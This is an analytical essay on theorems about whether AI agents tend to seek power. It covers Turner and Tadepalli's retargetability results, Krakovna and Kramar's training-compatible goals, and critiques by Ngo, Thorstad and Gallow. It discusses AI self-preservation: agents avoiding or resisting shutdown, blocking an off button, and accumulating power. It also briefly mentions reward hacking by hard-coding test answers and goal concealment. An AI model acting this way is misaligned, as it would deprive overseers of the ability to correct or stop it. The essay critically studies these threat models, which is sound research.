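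The choice of reward features can make an environment fail the conditions. Let the features be the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, with weights $a$ and $b$. Going left leads to the point $(-1,-1)$, with a reward of $-a-b$, and going right leads to $(1,1)$, with a reward of $a+b$. Swapping the weights changes neither reward, so if both weights are negative, every reward function in the orbit favours going left.

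Turner and Tadepalli build this restriction into their general theorem. Their definition requires each permuted goal to belong to the set of goals under consideration. If swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" produces a goal outside that set, the swap can't contribute to the count.

Turner argues that modellers can't choose the number of states freely, because an agent's inputs and available actions determine which situations it can distinguish. It would be factually wrong, for example, to claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is millions of states. This limits the modeller's freedom, but it doesn't settle which detectable differences will matter to the agent's goal, which is the disputed question in Dreamland.

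### Utilities over whole histories

A goal can also depend on the whole course of events. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* draws on earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah to distinguish preferences over future states of the world from preferences over entire histories of the universe. If preferences can be over histories, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to the actions it takes in each situation and 0 to all others. A robot that twitches forever is optimal for the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, so knowing that it maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

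The count also depends on what the utility function can take into account. For example, suppose a robot issues ten commands, with two choices each time. The first command either powers it down or keeps it on. If it stays on, each sequence of commands produces a different sequence of camera images, and the last image is one of four. If it powers down, the camera shows only darkness, but a log still records its commands. The last column assumes independent, identically distributed utilities.

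| What utility depends on | Outcomes after powering down | Outcomes after staying on | Share of utility functions that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and images | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Images only | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| Last image only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

When histories include the agent's commands, the two branches contain the same number of histories. Swapping these histories turns each utility function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and vice versa, so neither side has a majority. Turner found the same pattern in general. Utilities over actions and observations show no tendency to favour one side, utilities over observations alone show a strong tendency, and rewards on states show a moderate one.

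The tendency can disappear even if the modeller defines rewards only on states. If the modeller adds a complete log of past commands to every state and changes nothing else about the robot's world, a reward on states is in effect a utility over histories. When the same number of commands is always available, each state leads to the same number of new states. All states then have equal formal power under independent, identically distributed rewards, including those in which the robot is off.

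Turner responds that the goals people might give an agent have structure, and that the original result holds again for goals that ignore the log. This is reasonable for many goals, but some instructions concern what an agent does along the way, such as never entering the office or always asking before unlocking a door. Anyone applying the theorems has to decide how common such instructions are before counting goals.

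## Replacing optimality with retargetability

The theorems so far describe optimal policies, which real systems rarely follow in complicated environments. In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument works without optimality. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turned every version that favoured death into one that favoured survival. The argument works as long as the swap changes the agent's choice, even if that choice is a bad one. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if permuting its input can change its choices in this way.

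### The condition and the theorem

The definition covers any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$ and makes a choice. The parameter might be a utility function, a reward function that a programmer feeds into a training run, or the number on a dial. $f(X\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set $X$ when the parameter is $\theta$. For Pac-Man, let $A$ contain only death, and let $B$ contain the cherry and the apple. A setting of the parameter favours $B$ if $f(B\mid\theta) > f(A\mid\theta)$.

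The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Every orbit then contains at least as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$.

To guarantee a larger majority, one needs several permutations that don't get in each other's way. The procedure is multiply retargetable if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

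1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$.
2. The new settings all belong to $\Theta$, the set of settings under consideration.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

The second condition lets a user count only some goals. For example, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's training.

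Theorem 3.6 states that if these conditions hold, then for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\right| \;\geq\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|,$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over the members of the orbit of $\theta$ that lie in $\Theta$. So for each setting that favours the smaller set, at least $n$ favour the larger one.

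Suppose $k$ settings in one orbit favour $A$. Applying the first permutation to them gives $k$ distinct settings, because a permutation never turns two different settings into the same one. By the first two conditions, all $k$ favour $B$ and count towards the total. The other permutations each give another $k$. By the third condition, none of these groups overlap, so at least $nk$ settings favour $B$.

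Without the third condition, we could count the same safe settings more than once. Suppose a dial has six settings, and Pac-Man dies on 1, 2 and 3 and survives on the rest. One permutation swaps 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. Another swaps 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 4. Both turn the three fatal settings into the same three safe ones, so there are still only three safe settings to three fatal ones, even though there are two permutations.

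The theorem also strengthens the earlier results about optimal policies. The cleaning robot can stay forever in the off state, the kitchen or the office. Swapping the off state with either room gives $n = 2$, so when only average reward matters, at least twice as many versions of any reward function favour ending up in a room as favour being off. Consistent with this, 17 of the 30 arrangements of rewards counted earlier favoured the hall, more than twice the 7 that favoured powering down.

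At least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit either favours $B$ or is a tie, but ties could make up most of that share. The ratio in the theorem is also a whole number, so if the smaller set has two outcomes and the larger has three, the theorem guarantees a ratio of only one to one. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that one could prove a ratio of three to two for optimal choices.

These comparisons need not be transitive either. Suppose a dial with three settings controls a robot's chances of entering each of three rooms. On the first setting, the chances for rooms 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. On the second they are 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6, and on the third they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Twice as many settings make room 1 more likely than room 2 as the reverse. The same is true of room 2 over room 3, and of room 3 over room 1, so there is no room that the robot tends to choose overall.

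### Four choosers

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the condition with four ways of choosing between death, the cherry and the apple. The counts for the maximiser use utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

| Chooser | Settings that favour survival | Settings that favour death | Retargetable from death to fruit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest utility | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Yes, with $n = 2$ |
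| Picks an outcome at random | All | None | Yes, for any $n$ |
| Takes a number from 1 to 6, and picks death only on 1 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Yes, with $n = 5$ |
| Always picks death | None | All | No |

The maximiser is the familiar case, but the chooser with the dial shows that the parameter needn't describe anything the agent values. The number 4 is one of the five settings on which Pac-Man lives. It doesn't rank the cherry above the ghost or encode anything else about them.

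The random chooser has no goal, and its parameter has no effect on it. It survives with probability 2/3 on every setting because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. No setting favours death, so there is none for a permutation to reverse, and the condition holds automatically. A chooser that always picks the cherry satisfies it for the same reason, even though nobody could redirect it. The formal condition is therefore weaker than the word "retargetable" suggests. It excludes procedures that stay biased towards the smaller set when someone permutes the parameter, but it doesn't require the parameter to affect the choice.

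The chooser that always picks death fails the condition, no matter how capable it or its designer is. Suppose a brilliant engineer builds a Pac-Man player that can track down a ghost in any maze, and gives it the fixed goal of being eaten. This player pursues its goal skillfully, but no setting makes it survive. Having a goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for satisfying the condition.

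The random chooser does need to be able to reach whatever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing random actions to turning a steering wheel at random, and choosing a random outcome to driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man player that pressed random buttons would probably die early, even if avoiding the first ghost would let it reach thousands of outcomes.

### Which decision rules qualify

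Most of the decision rules that economists and AI researchers use to model imperfect agents satisfy the retargetability condition, provided that the larger set contains enough copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximise expected utility, minimise it, or draw a few options at random and take the best, as well as for Boltzmann-rational agents, satisficers and some quantilisers. A more general theorem covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, such as picking the outcome whose utility is closest to 7.

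A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. It picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and the "temperature" $T$ sets how erratic the agent is. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, it picks the best outcome 99.3% of the time, so it behaves almost like the maximiser. At a temperature of 20, it picks the best outcome only 42% of the time, so even when death has the highest utility, the agent is more likely to pick one of the two fruits than death.

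A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes with utilities of 10 and 5 both qualify. If death is the outcome with a utility of 0, the agent always survives. Otherwise it picks either death or one of the fruits, each with probability 1/2.

| Rule | Versions that favour survival | Versions that favour death | Ties | Average chance of survival |
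|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Random chooser | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the versions strictly favour survival under each of the four rules they tabulate, but only one-third do for this satisficer. The theorem still holds because no version favours death.

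The last column is the same for every rule because the rules ignore the names of the outcomes. Across all six versions, each outcome has the same average chance, 1/3. Survival covers two of the outcomes, so its average chance is 2/3. The count of versions varies between rules because it records only which side is more likely, not by how much. By that count, the random chooser favours survival more consistently than the maximiser does, though both survive equally often on average. The tendency towards survival in this example therefore comes from there being two fruits and one ghost, and isn't a sign of good decision-making.

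A decision rule can fall outside the theorem if it treats some outcomes differently regardless of their utilities. Some of the quantilisers that Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximisers do this. A quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over its options, ranks the options by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction of the distribution. The proof covers quantilisers whose starting distribution is uniform. But if the distribution gives death a 98% chance and each of two fruits 1%, an agent that picks from the top half chooses death at least 96% of the time under every permutation of the utility function. A system that imitates a cautious person could also fall outside the theorem, since its choices don't depend on a utility function that someone could permute.

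Training can also produce the required pattern. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that tries five actions over 100 trials, usually repeating the one that looks best and occasionally exploring another. Each action always gives the same reward, so the agent can learn the best action's value by trying it once. If it explores on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of trials, its chance of learning the best action is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$, which is 99.4% when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Swapping the rewards of two actions therefore almost always changes what the agent learns to do. The training process is retargetable from any action to the other four, with $n = 4$.

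### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms struggled with the game for years. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents would tend to leave the first room. They reason from the game's map and from scores that other researchers had published, without training any agents themselves.

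Whether retargetability favors power depends on which choices the parameter can change. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that picks its first action by reward alone avoids "down" under most versions of any reward function, because there are four other actions. If going down the ladder were the only way to survive, the same count would show that most versions lead to the agent's death. Retargetability over actions can therefore make agents less likely to keep power, so the analysis turns to where the agent ends up.

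Suppose a planner can bring about any screen reachable in 1,000 steps and picks the one with the highest reward. If the player leaves the room, the final screen can show other rooms and many more combinations of points and items. Turner and Tadepalli define $n$ as the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't calculate $n$, but they argue that it is very large, so the planner leaves the room under the great majority of versions of any reward function. This result assumes that a reward function can give each screen a reward unrelated to the rewards of other screens.

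The ratio is smaller for a more realistic kind of reward, which gives a fixed value to each item the player holds at the end. A planner that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with the value of any of the other three items gives $n = 3$, so at least three times as many versions of the reward favour leaving as favour staying.

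The analysis relies more on assumptions for agents that learn. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on the game, so it never reached the first key. It never received a reward for any item, so changing those rewards would not have changed what it learned. DQN can't be retargeted to leave the first room because it can't find the way out.

Next, Turner and Tadepalli imagine a better learner that can explore three more rooms and knows how to fetch a sword. They assume that every item has a different positive value. They reason that if this learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make the learner leave to get the sword.

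The conclusion holds for a competent learner, but the swap does little to explain why. In the paper's own example, the player can also finish with both the key and the sword, which is worth more than the key alone whenever both values are positive. A learner that found the best combination would leave the room under every setting and would satisfy the condition automatically, as the random chooser does. The swap matters only for a learner that overlooks this combination.

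They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that can solve the game, to be even more retargetable, because it discovers more of the available outcomes and remembers how to return to them. They describe it as "probably" good at exploring with rewards of this kind. One could test their expectation by training Go-Explore under several permutations of the item values and recording how often the trained players leave the room.

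### The process and the policy

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the process that turns a parameter into a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, which then plays the game. Training with a different reward function can produce a different policy, but changing the reward function after training doesn't change the policy unless someone resumes the training.

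The policy may also be very simple. The game is deterministic, so a fixed list of 1,000 button presses could take the player out of the room and through several others. This policy would count as power-seeking if the presses led to states with more formal power. But the list has no goal, and it would fail if someone moved a ladder. The process that produced it could still be highly retargetable, since a different reward function might have produced a different list.

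*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) blurs this distinction by suggesting that a policy tends to be retargetable if it is optimal for many reward functions. Such a policy is versatile, because someone could swap those reward functions without needing to change it. But retargetability requires the choice to change when a permutation turns a setting that favours $A$ into another one.

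So nobody can tell how retargetable a training process is by examining a single finished system. They would have to repeat the training with permuted rewards, or know enough about the process to predict what those rewards would produce.

### Are more useful algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms for training agents are retargetable. An algorithm that could only train agents to clean rooms would have few uses, so a good one must produce different behaviour for different rewards. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for staying at the start of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If someone swaps the rewards for staying and for finishing the game, a weak algorithm won't learn to finish, but a strong one might. They wrote in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous in this respect, because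 the algorithms of the time couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown.

The argument about exploration is convincing. An algorithm can't respond to a reward that it never finds, and DQN is a clear example. As algorithms improve, this obstacle disappears, and they can reach more of the outcomes that require survival.

But an algorithm can be useful for many tasks without being retargetable between the two sets of outcomes that matter. Suppose a company can train a household robot to do any of a hundred chores, and a separate circuit cuts the power whenever someone presses a button. Swapping the rewards for vacuuming and washing up changes what the robot does all day, but as long as it can't interfere with the circuit, pressing the button stops it whatever the rewards are. The training process is therefore retargetable between chores but not from stopping to carrying on.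 A very capable robot might learn to block the button, but that depends on what it can reach and what it learned in training, and its usefulness for housework doesn't determine either.

It is also unclear what makes one algorithm "more retargetable" than another. The number $n$ can't measure capability by itself, since the random chooser satisfies the condition for every $n$. In the Atari example, a better algorithm does respond to rewards that a worse one never finds, but showing a general trend would require a measure of how much the behaviour changes, and experiments on several algorithms.

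Even when a process is highly retargetable, we don't know which settings people will use. Thorstad, who expects many of his objections to the 2021 theorems to extend to later ones, argues that permuted values matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with them. Retargetability partly answers this objection, because the parameter may be something an engineer can change. A permuted reward function is then a setting someone could choose, not just a set of values the agent might have had. But engineers who want a robot to stop when asked have reasons to avoid most of those settings, and to discard a robot that turns out badly.

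Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. Their forecast about advanced systems also relies on an assumption they label as speculation, that training may give agents internal goals and that different reward functions may give them different ones. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. The theorem doesn't require internal goals, since a process that outputs lists of button presses can satisfy it. But the forecast depends on them, or something like them, because it concerns what agents will do in situations that their training didn't cover.

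## From reward functions to the goals a trained system learns

A robot trained with one reward function may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. A theorem about reward functions therefore applies to trained systems only when combined with a claim about what training produces. Turner's early work assumed that a trained agent's goal is the reward function used to train it, but Turner began to argue against this in 2022.

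### What a reward does during training

Turner's argument starts from what reinforcement learning algorithms compute, rather than from the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. That description makes it sound as if reward is the trained system's goal. In policy-gradient methods, a widely used family, a neural network takes an action, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The reward helps determine the size and direction of the adjustment.

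Suppose the cleaning robot's choice at the dock depends on a single weight $w$, and it goes into the hall with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. After a trip into the hall that earns a reward of $r$, the simplest algorithm of this kind changes the weight to

$$w + \alpha\, r\,(1-p),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that the engineer chooses. If $w$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the weight becomes 0.25 and the chance of going into the hall rises from 50% to 56%. The robot doesn't store the reward anywhere. Its next choice depends only on $w$.

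In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner describes reward as roughly a control on how much the network learns from each action. Algorithms usually compare the reward with what the agent could expect, so a reward of 1 can make an action less likely if the usual reward is 2.

One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that result, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. A clever robot might later work out that the button changes its weights. But the training has never strengthened a choice the robot made to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no particular reason to expect it to seize the button.

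Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it didn't produce people who care about that above all else.

This shows that reward isn't by definition a trained system's goal, but a system could still pursue reward, as AIXI does by construction. Turner limited the 2022 argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. A critic objected that even these methods could produce a network that plans internally to get reward. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts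 about it. Turner still expects it not to arise spontaneously, and points out that a model that cheats on a programming test by hard-coding the answers may not be pursuing the reward signal itself. Finding out whether a particular system pursues reward would require testing it.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already argued to Turner in an online exchange that optimal policies weren't worth studying. Ngo reasoned that the optimal policy for human reproduction would presumably have people born knowing enormous amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what actual people do. He also knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

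Turner replied that researchers often use algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy. He argued that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should have a strong explanation for the difference. Ngo pointed out that these proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state, and that almost none extend to the neural networks people use for hard problems.

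Turner also defended the theory as a simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being studied. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, and Ngo called such policies "a cheat sheet" rather than a skill, much like Block's machine that looks up its answers. Ngo compared assuming optimality to giving the cow infinite weight, so that a model meant to predict the cow rolling downhill actually predicts the hill falling into a black hole.

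Turner's best reply, which doesn't assume that the agent is optimal, is an analogy with chess. We can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can be confident that he won't let an amateur checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that an agent can achieve most goals better by avoiding shutdown, a more intelligent agent can see it too.

I think this reply works for an agent that has a goal, as Kasparov does when he plays chess. Ngo next questioned whether the agent would have the relevant kind of goal. Reward acts on a system during training, while instrumental reasoning would serve whatever goal the system had learned by the end of training. The goals networks tend to learn might be very different from the reward functions people can write down. Ngo gave a hypothetical in which networks easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for outcomes. They could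 then do well on almost every reward function without developing the instrumental goals Bostrom described. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but didn't accept that the idealised theory made people reason worse.

Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that failing to listen "made my work way less impactful". Turner also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, including the footnote about assuming that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals. Turner judged the revised version at least passable on this point. In a similar footnote, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge using "reward function" "somewhat loosely". They add that reward modifies how a network generalises, but doesn't ensure that the agent will keep optimising that reward outside the situations it trained on.

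Turner has become more critical of the work. In the 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner said that the paper written with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. In 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner called both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted the thousands of hours spent on the theorems.

### The utility function inside a planner

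Turner conceded the point to Ngo but maintained that the theorems have interesting implications for utility functions inside a planner. Such a planner uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of various plans, scores those outcomes with an internal utility function (for example, by how many diamonds they contain), and carries out the plan with the best score.

The theorems fit a trained system much better if it plans by scoring outcomes. Swapping the scores it gives two outcomes can change its choice immediately, whereas swapping two rewards after training doesn't change a finished network. For such a planner, the states in the theorem are the outcomes that its own model distinguishes. If the model treats every way of being switched off as the same outcome, they should be counted as one state.

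On this reading, training on a reward may give the system an internal utility function, and planning then turns that utility function into action. The theorems cover only the planning step. They don't establish whether a given network contains a planner or, if it does, which utility function the network learned.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar, of DeepMind, tried to bridge this gap in 2023. They asked which reward functions would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, rather than assuming that the agent adopts the one used to train it. They called these reward functions the training-compatible goal set. To belong to this set, a reward function must rank the action the agent took highest in every state it visited during training. They then assumed that training gives the agent one of these reward functions as its goal.

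One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward function that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level both fit the training perfectly. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

So even correct feedback throughout training didn't give the agent the intended goal. The example is weaker evidence that the agent had a goal at all, because an agent that had only learned to run right and jump over obstacles could have behaved the same way.

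The set contains far more than two reward functions. The agent's training behaviour can't reveal what value its goal gives to a state it never had the chance to visit, so Krakovna and Kramar allow any value there. The rest of their argument depends on this freedom.

### Swapping shutdown with a place to stay

Suppose the trained agent enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. Some of the states it can reach are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them with certainty. An example is a charging bay where a robot can park indefinitely.

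In Krakovna and Kramar's setup, the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the bay's reward on every visit. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to the bay, scaled so that a visit on the next step counts as 1. $V$ grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 for a patient enough agent.

Now take any goal in the set for which shutdown is optimal, with a reward of $r_{\text{off}}$ for shutdown and $r_{\text{bay}}$ for the bay. Heading for the bay would earn at least $V r_{\text{bay}}$, since no reward is negative. Shutdown is at least as good, so

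$$r_{\text{off}} \;\geq\; V\, r_{\text{bay}} \;>\; r_{\text{bay}}.$$

Swap the two rewards. Heading for the bay now earns at least $V r_{\text{off}}$, while shutdown earns only $r_{\text{bay}}$, so the new goal favours staying on. The agent never visited either place in training, so the new goal fits its training as well as the old one did. (Goals that assign zero to everything the agent can reach are an exception, because every action then ties.)

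Each recurrent state for which $V$ exceeds 1 provides one such swap. No two swaps produce the same goal, because each puts the high reward in a different place. With $n$ such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem 3.6 therefore guarantees at least $n$ goals that favour staying on for every goal that favours shutdown. The share that favours staying on is at least $n/(n+1)$.

With one such state, the guaranteed share is 1/2, and with nine it is 9/10. If the cleaning robot were at its dock in a wholly unfamiliar building, the kitchen and the office would both count, but the hall wouldn't, because the robot can't return to it. The robot needs two steps to reach either room, so $V = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1 when the discount rate is above 1/2. The guaranteed share is then 2/3.

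The actual share can be much larger, partly because the robot receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose every room is one step away, the robot can stay in any of them, the discount rate is 0.9, and the goal's rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the share of goals that favour staying on.

| Rooms | Guaranteed share | Share if "off" pays once | Share if "off" pays every step |
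|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 95% | 50% |
| 9 | 9/10 | All but one in 10 billion | 90% |

If the shutdown state gives its reward only once, a room with the same reward is worth ten times as much, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every room. In Turner's models, the shutdown state gives its reward on every step, like any other state where the agent can stay.

The choice of rule can also make the proof fail. At the dock, suppose the off state has a reward of 1, the kitchen 0.95, and everywhere else 0. If the off state gives its reward at every step and the discount rate is 0.9, powering down has a value of 9 and going to the kitchen about 7.7. Swapping the two rewards changes these values to 8.55 and 8.1. Powering down still has the higher value because the robot reaches the off state one step sooner than the kitchen.

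### What the result assumes

Krakovna and Kramar present this as a result under simplifying assumptions, and they call for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold. Counting the ones built into the definitions, the argument needs all of the following:

- The agent learns a goal, and this goal works like a reward function over states.
- The agent acts optimally for that goal, in the new situation as well as in training.
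- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can tell which state it is in.
- Rewards are never negative. If every way of carrying on had a negative reward, a shutdown state with a reward of 0 would be a relief.
- The discount rate is high enough for the agent to value at least one recurrent state at more than a single visit.
- One action leads to shutdown with certainty, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.
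- The new state and the shutdown state are both unfamiliar, and the agent can't get from the new state to anywhere it visited in training.
- Training draws the learned goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.

The proof also appears to require that the agent could not have reached the unfamiliar states during training, a condition Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose a robot always turned left in training but could have turned right into a room it never saw. A swap that puts a large reward in that room would make turning left a mistake, so the new goal would no longer fit the robot's behavior in training.

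Developers can influence whether the assumption that shutdown is unfamiliar holds. If they switch the agent off during training and reward it for letting them, its behaviour gives some evidence of how shutdown ranks under its goal, so the swap may no longer be available. An agent could still treat a different building or a different kind of off switch as a new case, but that depends on how it generalises, which the model leaves out.

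The uniform draw is the most doubtful assumption. Read literally, it doesn't define a probability, because rewards have no upper limit and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded set. The proof still works under the weaker assumption that a goal and its swapped versions are equally likely. Each goal that favours shutdown then has $n$ equally likely partners that favour staying on, so the chance of shutdown is at most $1/(n+1)$. But this weaker assumption still treats two goals as equally likely because they fit the training equally well.

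*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* offers a reason to reject that step. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. There are about 100 million pairs and about 20,000 possible sums. Almost all the functions that fit the examples give nonsense on other pairs. A function drawn uniformly from them would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each new sum right. Trained networks do far better, so training must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

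Belrose and Pope criticised a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that conceal their real goals because so many goals are compatible with doing so. Their objection also applies to a uniform draw of goals, but it doesn't establish which goals training favours. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to fetch the coin, but training favoured running to the end of the level.

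### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad objects that permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them, and this objection applies to learned goals too. The agent that values shutdown at 3 can shut down or enter one of two rooms with three states each. There are 1,680 distinct ways to rearrange its eight values among the states. If only the long run matters, shutdown is strictly the best choice in 321 of them (about 19%).

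Thorstad calls such permutations "motivationally inert". Turner and colleagues' model has no training environment and no process through which an agent acquires values, so it gives no reason to think that a slightly different design would have produced one of the other 1,679 arrangements. In the old-lady case, upbringing and moral learning made the helpful values much more likely than the reverse.

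Krakovna and Kramar's paper supplies part of what Thorstad finds missing. For states that the agent never encountered, the permuted values are ones it could actually have learned, because a goal that ranks shutdown highest and one that ranks it lowest can both fit everything the agent did in training. By contrast, the orbits that Turner and colleagues used in 2021 included every way of rearranging the rewards, however badly it fitted the agent's training.

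But the old-lady case still counts against this reply. A person who has never met this lady, or had a chance to rob anyone, doesn't approach the choice with arbitrary values. Their concern for other people carries over from earlier situations. A model that gives every unfamiliar state an unrelated reward rules out this carry-over.

Even a modest amount of carry-over from training changes the numbers a lot. In the nine-room example, rewards are uniform and the off state gives a reward at every step. If training has also taught the robot to value doing what people ask, and someone has asked it to switch off, the off state gets a fixed bonus. Training could also lower the off state's value, for instance by penalising every pause in the work.

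| Adjustment to the off state's reward | Share of goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1% |
| 0 | 10% |
| +0.2 | 30% |
| +0.5 | 60% |

Thorstad expects the carry-over from reward functions to learned goals to be mostly benign in advanced systems. Known failures often involve simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Thorstad argues that a system trained on text covering nearly all human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake, and that language models show a good grasp of morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

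That answer shows that the model can predict what people would want. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent, because a system can predict human values accurately without acting on them. Broad training does make an independent random reward for every new state seem unrealistic. But it doesn't settle whether the adjustment in the table should be positive or negative, because a language model's training text includes a lot about people switching machines off, including stories in which the machines resist.

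## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Suppose that training does produce a goal pursuer, but nobody knows what its goal is. Bostrom's thesis is about agents of this kind. Thorstad finds two claims inside it and adds a third, which arguments for an AI catastrophe need:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
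- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Most people work for money and a few rob banks, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to most people.

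Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* similarly distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, who is still unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about its desires. This answer is right about time and effort but less convincing about the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

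### Which claims the 2021 theorems support

Turner and colleagues show that states with more options tend to have more power. This supports Goal Realization, since formal power measures how well an agent could do on average. Their results about optimal actions come closer to supporting Goal Pursuit, if the agent acts optimally and every permuted version of its goal is equally likely. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that such theorems may establish Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for gaining power. The theorems also don't establish how far an agent would go in pursuing these aims.

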